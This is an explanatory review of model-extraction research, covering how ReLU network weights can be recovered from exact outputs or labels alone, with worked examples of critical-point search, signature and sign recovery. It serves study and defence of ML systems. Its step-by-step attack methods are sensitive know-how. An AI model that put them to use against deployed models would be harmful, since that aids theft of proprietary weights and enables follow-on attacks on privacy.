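# Recovering neural network weights from queries: exact and high-fidelity model extraction

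## What counts as copying a network, and what queries can reveal

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model by querying it. A company trains a neural network, keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on its own servers, and sells answers through an interface. An attacker chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. From those pairs, the attacker may train an imitation of the queried model, called the oracle, or calculate the oracle's weights directly. Owners have reason to object to both because good models are expensive to build. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, add that someone with the weights can more easily craft inputs that evade a spam filter, or reconstruct private data used in training.

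Some researchers treat recovering a network's weights as codebreaking. Both a cipher and a neural network are functions with secret values, the key in one case and the weights in the other. Cipher designers work hard to prevent chosen inputs from revealing the key, while network designers have mostly focused on accuracy.

### The network and its outputs

Most of the theory concerns fully connected ReLU networks. A layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix A and adds a bias vector b; then ReLU, the function max(0, z), turns every negative entry into zero. With two hidden layers the whole network is

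f(x) = A₃ · ReLU(A₂ · ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Each row of A₁ or A₂, together with its bias, is one neuron. It computes a weighted sum z and outputs z if z is positive (the neuron is active) and zero otherwise. f is linear in each region of input space where no neuron switches between active and inactive. Its slope changes only at critical points, which are inputs where some neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero. Convolutional layers, common in image models, fit the same formula because a convolution is a matrix product with a special structure.

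For a classifier, f(x) is a list of raw scores, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. An interface may return less than the full list of logits. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of access: all logits, scores for all classes, scores for the top k classes, the winning label with its score, and the label alone, called a hard label. Returning probabilities instead of logits hides little from the attacker, because softmax loses only a constant added to every logit. With ten classes, a hard label carries at most about 3.3 bits per query, far less than the 640 bits that ten double-precision logits can carry.

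### Accuracy, fidelity, equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues sort attackers by motive. A thief wants to stop paying for the service and needs a copy with high task accuracy, which is how often the copy gives the correct answer. A reconnaissance attacker wants to prepare a further attack, such as finding inputs that cause the original to make mistakes or working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. This attacker needs high fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, including where the original is wrong. The two goals conflict when the original makes mistakes. For example, if it labels a blurred 7 as a 1, the thief would like the copy to label it 7, but the reconnaissance attacker needs the copy to label it 1.

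Fidelity always refers to some distribution of inputs, usually the natural one. Functional equivalence is the limit, where copy and original agree on every possible input, sensible or not. Computers round their arithmetic, so exact agreement is too much to ask, and Carlini and colleagues use a version with two tolerances. Models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr over x in S of [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

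Here ε is the error the attacker will accept, and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may be larger. They take S to be all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1, and report ε for δ = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0. When δ = 0, ε is a worst-case bound on the error over S.

### Why the literal weights stay out of reach

None of these goals requires recovering the original weights, because no set of queries could identify them uniquely. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with the matching columns of the next weight matrix, leaves the output unchanged. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any c > 0 and its outgoing weights by 1/c also leaves the output unchanged.

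Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights (2, −1), bias 1 and outgoing weight 3. On the input (1, 0.5), its weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so it contributes 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 to the next layer. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by c = 4 and dividing the outgoing weight by c gives weights (8, −4), bias 4 and outgoing weight 0.75. The sum is then 10, and the contribution is still 7.5. On the input (−1, 1), the two sums are −2 and −8, so both versions contribute zero. With c = −1, however, the sum on the first input becomes −2.5, and ReLU reduces the contribution from 7.5 to zero. An attacker therefore has to recover the sign of the unknown multiple but not its size.

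Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, list further changes that don't affect a network's output, such as merging two identical neurons or deleting one whose outgoing weights are all zero. Identifiability theory is the study of whether any ambiguity remains after these. For networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved under technical conditions that complete knowledge of the output determines the number of layers, their widths, the weights and the biases, up to the order of the neurons and flips of sign. Sign flips remain possible because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so negating both a neuron's input and its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Fefferman and Markel (1993) had stated the result a year earlier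 in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*.

Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give an example in which the networks have different depths. ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) has two hidden layers and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has one, but both rise from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and are flat elsewhere.

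For a fixed architecture, Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, found conditions under which the function determines the weights up to the order and positive scaling of the neurons. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that an open set of weight settings has this property whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. The number of independent directions in which the function can vary is then the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters and 10 such directions.

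However, Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of deep networks that have no removable neuron but in which some weights can change without affecting the output. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, explain one way this happens. A first-layer neuron changes the slope of the output along its boundary only where some second-layer neuron is active. If every second-layer neuron is inactive along that whole boundary, the output does not reveal where the boundary lies.

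All of this assumes that the attacker knows the function everywhere, which no finite number of queries can provide. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) show that, given any finite list of inputs, a small triangular bump can fit into a gap between them. A three-neuron ReLU network that computes the bump outputs zero on the entire list, and so does a different network with a different bump, so the queries can't distinguish the two. For networks with analytic activations such as tanh, 2q + 1 almost arbitrarily chosen queries determine the function, where q is the number of parameters. Yet ReLU networks are easier to recover in practice. The theorem doesn't give a procedure for finding the tanh network, while the attack of Carlini and colleagues works by searching for the kinks in ReLU networks and would fail on a smooth activation.

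### Training on the oracle's answers

The obvious way to copy a classifier is to label some data with it and train another classifier on those labels. This works well for theft. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the training images without labels and allowed 250 queries. The copy reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for the original.

Training a copy on the oracle's answers does not produce an equivalent network. To measure how close a copy could get, Jagielski and colleagues trained one on the oracle's answers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, ten times per setting. They varied the random starting weights and the random order of the training batches separately, then measured agreement on three kinds of input.

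| Inputs | All randomness free | Both seeds fixed to the oracle's |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples (images altered to fool the oracle) | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Uniformly random pixels | 60.2% | 65.7% |

With both seeds fixed, the only remaining difference between training runs was the order in which graphics processors carried out their arithmetic, and that was enough to produce different models. The models were about 90% accurate, so most of the 93% agreement comes from easy pictures that any decent classifier gets right. Agreement on random pixels is a better test of equivalence, since the training data hardly constrain the network there. Deterministic hardware might remove the remaining difference, but only for an attacker who already had the victim's data, settings and seeds, which Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask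 'How?'*, call clearly unrealistic.

Theory supports this for at least one class of networks. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof by Das and co-workers that the number of samples needed to learn a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with its depth, if the learner uses the data only through noisy averages. This result applies to ordinary gradient descent, but not to an attack that compares individual outputs to many decimal places.

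### Networks built to resist

Calculating the weights directly has limits too. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks of width 3k require on the order of p^k queries even when the attacker sees the logits, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. In their construction, three ReLUs make a tent, a function of one coordinate that peaks at 1 inside a short interval and is zero outside it. The network adds up k tents on k different coordinates, subtracts k − 1, and applies one more ReLU. The result is positive only if all k coordinates lie in their intervals, which together define one small box. There are p^k possible boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out at most one of them. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so a network with 12 tent neurons (k = 4) can require about 4.3 billion queries, and one with 24 (k = 8) about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

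How serious this is depends on the definition of success. A network that always outputs zero agrees with the k = 4 example on all but one in 4.3 billion inputs, which satisfies the (ε, δ) criterion with δ = 10⁻⁹. The theorem matters when the copy must be strictly equivalent, or when the owner has hidden something important in the box.

Checking a finished copy is also hard. Jagielski and colleagues show that testing whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so a fast general method would also solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof encodes the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the integers in a list add up to a target T. Each input is 0 or 1 and determines whether an integer is included, the integers serve as weights, and three neurons form a tent-shaped function that gives a non-zero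 output only if the sum equals T. The network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero exactly when no selection adds up to T. The inputs must be restricted to 0 and 1 because real-valued inputs could reach any sum. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that over real inputs the test is fast for networks with one hidden layer but intractable (coNP-complete) for those with two or more.

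*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) describes a broader barrier. An efficient algorithm can learn one-hidden-layer ReLU networks from queries, but under plausible cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all deeper networks of constant depth, because some of them behave like pseudorandom functions.

Attacks on trained networks succeed anyway because the hard cases are specially designed. The box network depends on its outer ReLU, which hides the kinks of the tents almost everywhere, and training for accuracy does not favor that arrangement. In a typical trained network, many neurons' boundaries cut across the input space and leave visible kinks, which Jagielski and colleagues use to calculate the weights of a one-hidden-layer network without any training. Blum and Rivest showed that fitting even a three-neuron network to a given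 list of examples is NP-complete, but that result doesn't apply here because the attacker chooses the inputs.

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove that their algorithm recovers networks with one hidden layer, and many with two, in polynomial time (time that grows as a power of the network's size rather than exponentially). The proof assumes that the weights are in general position, meaning roughly that they avoid exact coincidences.

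For deeper networks, the argument relies more on experiments. The main worry is a neuron that almost never switches between active and inactive. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-active neurons only in freshly initialised networks, never after training, and they argue that such a neuron does little harm because the next layer can absorb its nearly linear behaviour. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disagrees, giving examples of neurons in trained networks that are practically impossible to switch without exponentially many queries.

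### The linear case

Inside one region a ReLU network is a linear function, so it helps to see how completely a linear model gives itself away. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked models with a logistic output, among others, including models on the commercial services BigML and Amazon. Logistic regression returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), and solving for the exponent gives

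ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

Every query thus gives one linear equation in the unknown weights w and bias β, so d + 1 independent queries are enough for a model with d input features. Suppose d = 2. The input (0, 0) returns 0.731, so β = 1. The input (1, 0) returns 0.953, so w₁ + β = 3 and w₁ = 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.5, so w₂ + β = 0 and w₂ = −1. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports that, in the experiments, an average of 41 queries gave copies of such models with no errors on test data or random inputs. When the interface returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues used retraining instead, which was less effective.

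Lowd and Meek (2005) showed in *Adversarial Learning* that labels alone can be enough to recover a linear classifier. They had in mind spammers who want to know which words to change. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and changes the features of the first into those of the second, one at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight, and the direction of the change gives its sign. Since multiplying all the weights and the threshold by a positive number doesn't change any label, the attacker can set the size of this weight to 1. A binary search along this feature then finds a point almost on the boundary, and moving back one unit gives a point at a known distance from it.

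From there the attacker changes each of the other features in turn until the label flips again. The larger a feature's weight, the smaller the change needed. In the example above, with w₁ rescaled from 2 to 1, the label flips when the second feature changes by 2, so the size of w₂ is 1/2, and the direction of the change shows that w₂ is negative. Lowd and Meek prove that this search finds every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε in polynomially many queries, provided the attacker has a lower bound on the ratio between any two non-zero weights. The search needs features that can vary continuously. If each feature can only be present or absent, like words in an email, even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete.

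## Recovering weights from exact numerical outputs

An attacker can recover a logistic model's weights because the same linear equation holds for every input. A ReLU network follows a different linear equation in each region of its input space, but the equations on the two sides of a boundary differ only by the contribution of one neuron. If the outputs are precise enough, an attacker can subtract one equation from the other to recover that neuron's weights.

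Milli and colleagues (2019) described this attack in theory for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed an oracle that returns gradients, the slopes of the output along each input coordinate. Jagielski and colleagues made the attack work with ordinary queries. They estimated a slope by finite differences, querying two nearby inputs and dividing the change in output by the distance between them.

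### One hidden layer, step by step

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 5).

The attacker knows this layout but none of the numbers, and starts by looking for critical points, where the output's slope changes, along a straight line through input space. On the line x₂ = 0, the slope is 0 up to x₁ = −5, then 1 up to x₁ = 1, and 4 after that. Repeatedly halving an interval would find these critical points, but each query would add only about one binary digit of precision.

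Jagielski and colleagues use a faster method, which extends the line at each end of an interval and checks the output where the two lines meet. At x₁ = −2 the output is 3 and the slope is 1, and at x₁ = 3 the output is 14 and the slope is 4. The lines through these points meet at x₁ = 1, where both equal 6. The oracle also returns 6 there, so (1, 0) is a critical point. If the attacker had started from x₁ = −7 instead of −2, where the output and slope are both 0, the lines would have met at x₁ = −0.5 with a value of 0. The true output there is 4.5, so the interval contains more than one kink and needs splitting.

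At (1, 0) the attacker measures how much the slope jumps along each input coordinate. Along x₁ it goes from 1 to 4, a jump of 3, and along x₂ it goes from −1 to 5, a jump of 6. The second neuron is active on both sides of this point, so it doesn't affect the jumps. Each jump is the absolute value of one of the first neuron's incoming weights, multiplied by that neuron's outgoing weight. Dividing one jump by the other cancels the outgoing weight and shows that the second incoming weight is twice the size of the first.

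To compare the weights' signs, the attacker measures the jump in the direction (1, 1). The jump is 9, the sum of 3 and 6, so the signs match; if they were opposite, it would be 3. At the critical point the weighted sum plus the bias is zero, so 1·1 + 2·0 + b = 0 and b = −1. The attacker recovers the other neuron in the same way from the kink at (−5, 0).

| Critical point | Jump along x₁ | Jump along x₂ | Jump along (1, 1) | Weights | Bias |
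|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1, 2 | −1 |
| (−5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −1 | 5 |

The last two columns give each neuron's signature, which is its weights and bias up to an unknown non-zero multiple. The attacker has scaled each signature so that its first weight is 1. The attacker still needs the sign of that multiple but can't determine it from the kink, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ by z, which is a straight line, and so have the same kink.

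Sign recovery therefore needs a different test. At (−3, 2), both weighted sums are zero. A step of (1/3, 1/3) raises the first neuron's sum to 1, leaves the second's at 0, and changes the output by 3. The opposite step leaves the output unchanged. The first neuron is therefore active where x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 is positive, which matches the signature in the table. If the signature had the wrong sign, the two results would be swapped. For the second neuron, a step of (2/3, −1/3) changes the output by 1 and the opposite step leaves it unchanged, which determines that neuron's sign. The method needs a hidden layer no wider than the input, since otherwise the attacker can't change each sum separately.

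The attacker can now compute the hidden layer's output for any input. The network's final output is a linear function of the hidden layer's output, so the attacker can find the remaining weights and bias by solving a few linear equations. In the example, the sign queries have already given the outgoing weights, 3 and 1, and the final bias, 0. In a deeper network, the attacker treats the recovered layer's outputs as the inputs of a network with one fewer layer and repeats the process.

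### Deeper networks

A line through the input space of a deep network crosses boundaries from every layer, and the attacker doesn't know which layer each boundary comes from. Rolnick and Körding (2020) used the boundaries' shapes to tell them apart. A first-layer neuron has a flat boundary, but a deeper neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, because one of the deeper neuron's inputs switches on or off there. Their theory covers deep networks, though their implementation recovered only the first two layers. In a comparison by Carlini and colleagues, Rolnick and Körding's attack used about 4 million queries on a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons and failed in all ten attempts when the layers had 20. Carlini and colleagues' own attack needed about 65,000 queries for the smaller network and 140,000 for the larger one.

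To identify first-layer neurons, Carlini and colleagues compute a signature at every critical point as if the point belonged to a first-layer neuron. Critical points of the same first-layer neuron give the same signature, while those of deeper neurons should give unrelated signatures because the active neurons in earlier layers differ from point to point. The attacker keeps the signatures that repeat.

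After the first layer, the attacker cannot change a neuron's inputs one at a time, so they take small random steps in the network's input, use the recovered layers to calculate how each step changes the inputs to the next layer, and solve a system of linear equations for the weights. On average, half the neurons in the previous layer are inactive at each critical point and output zero, so the attacker recovers only a partial signature from each one.

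Suppose one point gives (1, 2, ?, 4, ?) and another gives (3, 6, ?, ?, 15). The first two entries agree up to a factor of 3, so the attacker divides the second vector by 3 and combines the two into (1, 2, ?, 4, 5). To find the missing entry, the attacker follows the neuron's boundary around its bends to a region where the third neuron of the previous layer is active.

Rounding errors also grow with depth. Finite differences give the first layer's weights to about one part in a million, but by the second layer the error is about one part in ten thousand, which can be enough to prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues therefore refine each layer before moving on. They use the rough weights to predict where a neuron's critical points lie, query nearby to find their exact positions, and solve for the weights that make the neuron's input sum zero at all of them. This reduces the relative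 error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

Recovering the signs took the most computation. The method from the worked example still applies if the layers shrink quickly enough, but most networks of interest do not have this shape. For those networks, Carlini and colleagues try all 2ⁿ combinations of signs in a layer of n neurons. For each combination, they compute the layer's outputs at many critical points of one neuron in the next layer. If the combination is right, a single set of weights and bias makes that neuron's sum zero at every point, which almost certainly cannot happen with a wrong combination. The number of queries grows only linearly with n, but the computation grows exponentially. A layer of 10 neurons has 1,024 combinations, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

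The attack assumes the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real-valued input, and sees the complete output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. The activations must be ReLU, which Carlini and colleagues consider the only fundamental restriction. Under these conditions they recovered a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters in under an hour. The extraction used 2^21.5 queries (about 3 million), and the worst-case output error was 2^−24.7 (about 4 × 10⁻⁸). Their deepest example had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters.

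### Matching labels with the wrong numbers

The earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues copied a network with about 100,000 parameters trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The copy gave the same label as the original on 99.98% of the 10,000 test images. But when Carlini and colleagues evaluated the attack on their 100,480-parameter network, the worst-case output error was 2^5.1, or about 34.

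These figures measure different things. A label stays the same as long as the same logit remains the highest, even if all the logits are somewhat wrong. Test images also cover only a tiny part of the domain that the worst-case figure applies to.

Jagielski and colleagues traced the label disagreements to slope estimates, about one in 10,000 of which was wrong. A wrong weight also makes the bias wrong, because the attacker calculates the bias from the weights. In the worked example, an attacker who read the first weight as 1.1 instead of 1 would calculate the bias as −1.1. The neuron's sum would then be wrong even at x₁ = 0, where the first weight has no effect. Such errors probably also explain the large worst-case figure, though neither team tested this. Jagielski and colleagues then repaired the recovered network by training it, which raised label agreement to 100% at 100,000 parameters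 and gave 99.31% at 400,000.

### Finding signs without trying every combination

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the exponential search with three methods that run in polynomial time. One solves a system of equations for a whole layer at once. The attacker makes small steps around an input and records how the output changes. From the signatures, the attacker knows how far each step moves every neuron's sum, apart from the sign, and can solve for how strongly each neuron affects the output. This strength is zero for an inactive neuron, so the solution shows which neurons are inactive at that input, and the neurons' signs follow. The method takes only one query more than the number of neurons, but it needs at least as many independent directions of movement as there are neurons, which deep layers rarely allow. In a network with 256 neurons per layer, the researchers found that the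 inputs to the later layers could vary in only about 68 independent directions around a typical point.

For these layers they introduced the neuron wiggle. The attacker starts at a critical point of the target neuron and calculates a tiny change to the network's input that moves this neuron's sum as far as possible. The best change runs parallel to the neuron's weights, or as close to parallel as the available directions allow. Other neurons' sums change too, but usually much less, because in a wide layer their weight vectors are close to perpendicular to the target's. The attacker then applies the change in both directions. In one direction the target neuron is active and its change affects the output, while in the other ReLU blocks it. The direction with the larger output change is probably the active one.

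The other neurons can make this comparison give the wrong answer. Suppose the target contributes 5 to the output when active, and the others contribute 2 in one direction and −2 in the other. If the target is active in the first direction, the output changes are 7 and −2, and the attacker correctly picks the first. If the target instead contributes 3, and the others contribute −2 on the active side and 2 on the other, the changes are 1 and 2, and the attacker picks the wrong side. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore repeat the test at 200 critical points, take a majority vote, and use the share of votes for the winning sign as the confidence. Voting helps because the neurons' effects on the output vary between critical points.

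In the last hidden layer those effects are the same everywhere, so for a neuron with a small outgoing weight, every vote could give the wrong sign. Canales-Martínez and colleagues use a separate method for this layer. They first use the size of each neuron's kink to measure its fixed effect on the output. For any input, the signature then leaves two possible values for the neuron's output, one for each sign. The network's total output on each input gives a linear equation in the unknown signs, and enough random inputs determine all the signs together.

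They tested the methods on a network that sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. It had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. They used the equations for the first two layers, the wiggle for layers three to seven, and the separate method for the eighth. The wiggle got three signs wrong in its five layers, all with low confidence, and they expected to correct these errors by using more critical points.

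This experiment recovered only the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had every signature, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can extract a network of this size from queries alone. The reported time of about half an hour is a projection for a computer with 256 cores. The wiggle took nearly four minutes per neuron, or more than 80 hours for five layers if the neurons are processed one at a time.

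### Why signature recovery stopped at the third layer

In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) ran signature and sign recovery together and found that signature recovery now took most of the time. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, they had recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer when they stopped after 36 hours. They also found that extra critical points often failed to raise confidence in doubtful signs, so they went back to trying all sign combinations for those neurons.

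*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) showed that the original method gives wrong answers in deeper layers, so more computing time would not have been enough. One cause is that the previous layer's outputs can vary in too few independent directions. If three neurons in that layer are active but its outputs can move in only two independent directions, the equations for the three weights have infinitely many solutions. In a network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points gave a unique solution.

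They address this by combining critical points before choosing a weight vector. Each of a neuron's critical points leaves a set of possible weight vectors, and the true vector, up to scale, is in all of these sets. Intersecting the sets in pairs made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable.

The other cause is that deeper neurons can pass the test for repeated signatures. If two critical points of a deeper neuron have the same active neurons in the layers between it and the layer under attack, their signatures match and appear to belong to the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues check for this by extending the boundary at a critical point as a flat surface and querying the oracle at up to 100 places where that surface meets boundaries they have already recovered. If the true boundary has left the flat surface at any of these places, it must have bent at a neuron they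 have not yet found, so the critical point belongs to a deeper layer. Some deeper neurons still pass this check, so Liu and colleagues also discard groups of matching signatures that are unusually small or that match many known deeper points.

To recover the signs, they combine the system of equations with the wiggle. They first use the wiggle to identify inactive neurons with high confidence, which removes enough unknowns to solve the equations for the rest. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same layout as the one Canales-Martínez and colleagues used, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, while the combination got all of them right. They again gave the attack the correct weights of all earlier layers.

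Liu and colleagues also ran the whole attack from queries alone. It completed all eight hidden layers of two networks with eight neurons per layer. The MNIST network took about 1 hour 47 minutes and roughly 300 million queries, and the CIFAR-10 network took about 19 hours 31 minutes and roughly 930 million queries. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 of the 16 signatures, with low precision.

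The copies of the two eight-neuron networks were incomplete. They contained more than 99.6% of the weights that can affect the output, but most of those weights are in the first layer, which has 3,072 inputs in the CIFAR-10 network. A single missing weight in a later layer can affect many inputs, and in the CIFAR-10 copy one affected 23% of them. Coverage, which Liu and colleagues define as the share of inputs that don't depend on any missing weight, was about 73% for CIFAR-10 and 75% for MNIST. They measured it over a box extending 1,000 units from the origin along every coordinate, so it is weak evidence of how the copies behave on real images.

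More queries can find some of the missing weights but not all. If a neuron's critical points all lie where a certain neuron in the previous layer is inactive, the attack can't measure the weight between the two neurons, even if both are active elsewhere.

### Other kinds of network

Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect the approach to work for other piecewise-linear activations, such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. They say it applies to convolutional networks without modification, but leave transformers, the architecture behind large language models, as an open problem. Carlini and colleagues believe that attackers could eventually succeed without knowing the network's architecture, although their own attack and the end-to-end runs of Liu and colleagues require that knowledge.

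## Label-only attacks, defences and side channels

The attacks on exact outputs all measure slopes, so the obvious defence is to return only the predicted class, as several of the researchers who designed those attacks recommended. Without scores, an attacker cannot detect a neuron switching unless the label changes at the same input.

An attacker who sees only labels can still locate the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the top two logits are equal. Within one linear region the logits are linear functions of the input, so the boundary is flat. Where a neuron switches on or off, the slopes of the logits change and the boundary bends. Each bend is therefore a critical point of some neuron, and the attacker can find these points by searching for bends.

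In 2024, Chen, Dong and colleagues published the first label-only attack that recovers an equivalent network, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. The attack handles only two classes and has to guess which neurons are active at each boundary point. They estimate that the computation grows as n · 2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k hidden layers. With two hidden layers, four neurons need about 17 million steps and ten need about 5 × 10³⁴. The number of queries also grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ.

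### From bends to weights

The bends make this guessing unnecessary. Take the earlier example network,

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 5),

and suppose the interface returns "low" when f is below 6, "medium" between 6 and 9, and "high" above 9. (A classifier with logits 0, f − 6 and 2f − 15 does exactly this.) Near (1, 0), the boundary between low and medium follows the line x₁ − x₂ = 1 where the first neuron is inactive and 4x₁ + 5x₂ = 4 where it is active. The two lines meet at (1, 0), so the boundary bends there. The boundary between medium and high bends in the same way at (3, −1). The line through the two bends is x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, which gives the first neuron's signature.

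*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, Eurocrypt 2025) applies this idea to deep networks with any number of classes. The attacker uses binary search between two inputs with different labels to find a point on the decision boundary. A second boundary point nearby gives a direction to follow. The attacker moves in that direction until the boundary turns away, which locates a bend.

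Next the attacker measures the orientation of the flat pieces on both sides of the bend. On the piece 4x₁ + 5x₂ = 4, an attacker who raises x₁ by 0.05 must lower x₂ by 0.04 to return to the boundary, so the coefficients are in the ratio 4 to 5. Each further input coordinate needs its own search, so this step takes many queries for images.

With three inputs, the two pieces are planes that meet in a line. The neuron's own boundary is a plane containing that line, but one line doesn't determine how the plane is tilted. A second bend of the same neuron gives another line in the same plane, and the two lines determine it. The attacker can also group bends by neuron by checking whether their lines share a plane, since two lines in space rarely do by chance. With only two inputs, as in the example, any two bends lie on a line, so the attacker would need a third to confirm that they belong to the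 same neuron.

The attacker then works layer by layer, as in the attacks on exact outputs. In the space of the recovered layers' outputs, the next layer's boundaries are flat, so the attacker can group bends in the same way. Inactive neurons leave gaps in the signatures, which the attacker fills using further bends. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a few thousand bends were enough for the early layers, but later layers could require millions because some neurons were almost never active.

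To recover the sign, the attacker starts at one of the neuron's bends and walks along the decision boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. On the side where the neuron is active, its output also changes the input to later layers, so the next bend tends to come sooner. A single walk is weak evidence. If 55% of walks give the correct sign, the attacker needs about 1,000 walks for 99% confidence.

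### The million-parameter result

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. They report extracting all the parameters, usually to at least 18 bits of precision, with every sign correct. However, they used the true weights to shorten or replace several steps.

| Step | How the team ran it on the CIFAR-10 network |
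|---|---|
| Finding bends | Calculated the decision boundary's orientation from the true weights instead of measuring it with queries |
| Grouping bends by neuron | Left the grouping out of the timed run, since comparing all pairs would have taken weeks |
| Recovering signatures | Assumed perfect knowledge of all earlier layers |
| Recovering signs | Started from known critical points of each neuron, with the boundary orientations given |

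The reported times, about 16 hours for the signatures and 8.5 hours for the signs on a 256-core machine, therefore leave out much of the work a real attacker would have to do. The experiment is good evidence that the separate steps work at this size, but it did not recover the network from labels alone.

Carlini and colleagues later added a complete label-only run on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They built it by hand, with perpendicular weight vectors in each layer and biases that made every neuron active on about half of the sampled inputs. Both choices make signs much easier to recover than in a trained network.

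### Neurons that never switch

The attack takes polynomial time only if the attacker can find bends for every neuron without too many queries. Akira Ito, Takayuki Miura and Yosuke Todo dispute this assumption in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. A persistent neuron, which is active on practically every input, causes almost no bends. Ito, Miura and Todo trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and found neurons whose chance of being inactive shrank exponentially with depth. The share of bends that belonged to a neuron was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is active. Bends from a neuron that is inactive on one input in a million are therefore about 250,000 times rarer than bends from one that is active half the time.

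An attacker can leave out a neuron that is always inactive, because its output is zero. A persistent neuron passes a changing value to the next layer, so leaving it out removes a term from the equations for every neuron that uses this value. To measure the effect, the three researchers left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error in the signatures at first, but the improvement then levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks.

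Their solution, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that a neuron that never switches is just a linear function. Suppose a persistent neuron computes p = 2a − b + 10 from two outputs a and b of the layer before it, and a neuron in the next layer computes 3p + c − 4, where c comes from an ordinary neuron. Substituting for p gives

3(2a − b + 10) + c − 4 = 6a − 3b + c + 26.

The next-layer neuron does switch, and its bends reveal the ratios 6 : −3 : 1. The attacker can recover the persistent neuron's weights from these as 2 : −1, up to a multiple, and add that neuron to the copy without a ReLU. Its sign and bias no longer matter, because the next layer's weights and bias can absorb them.

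If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker can recover only a mixture of their weights from each neuron in the next layer. The attacker collects at least as many mixtures as there are persistent neurons and uses them in place of the original weights. This works because linear functions can be recombined freely as long as there is no ReLU between them. In a test on an MNIST network with 13 persistent neurons in a layer of 256, the method found the correct number of persistent neurons and almost exactly the correct set of possible mixtures.

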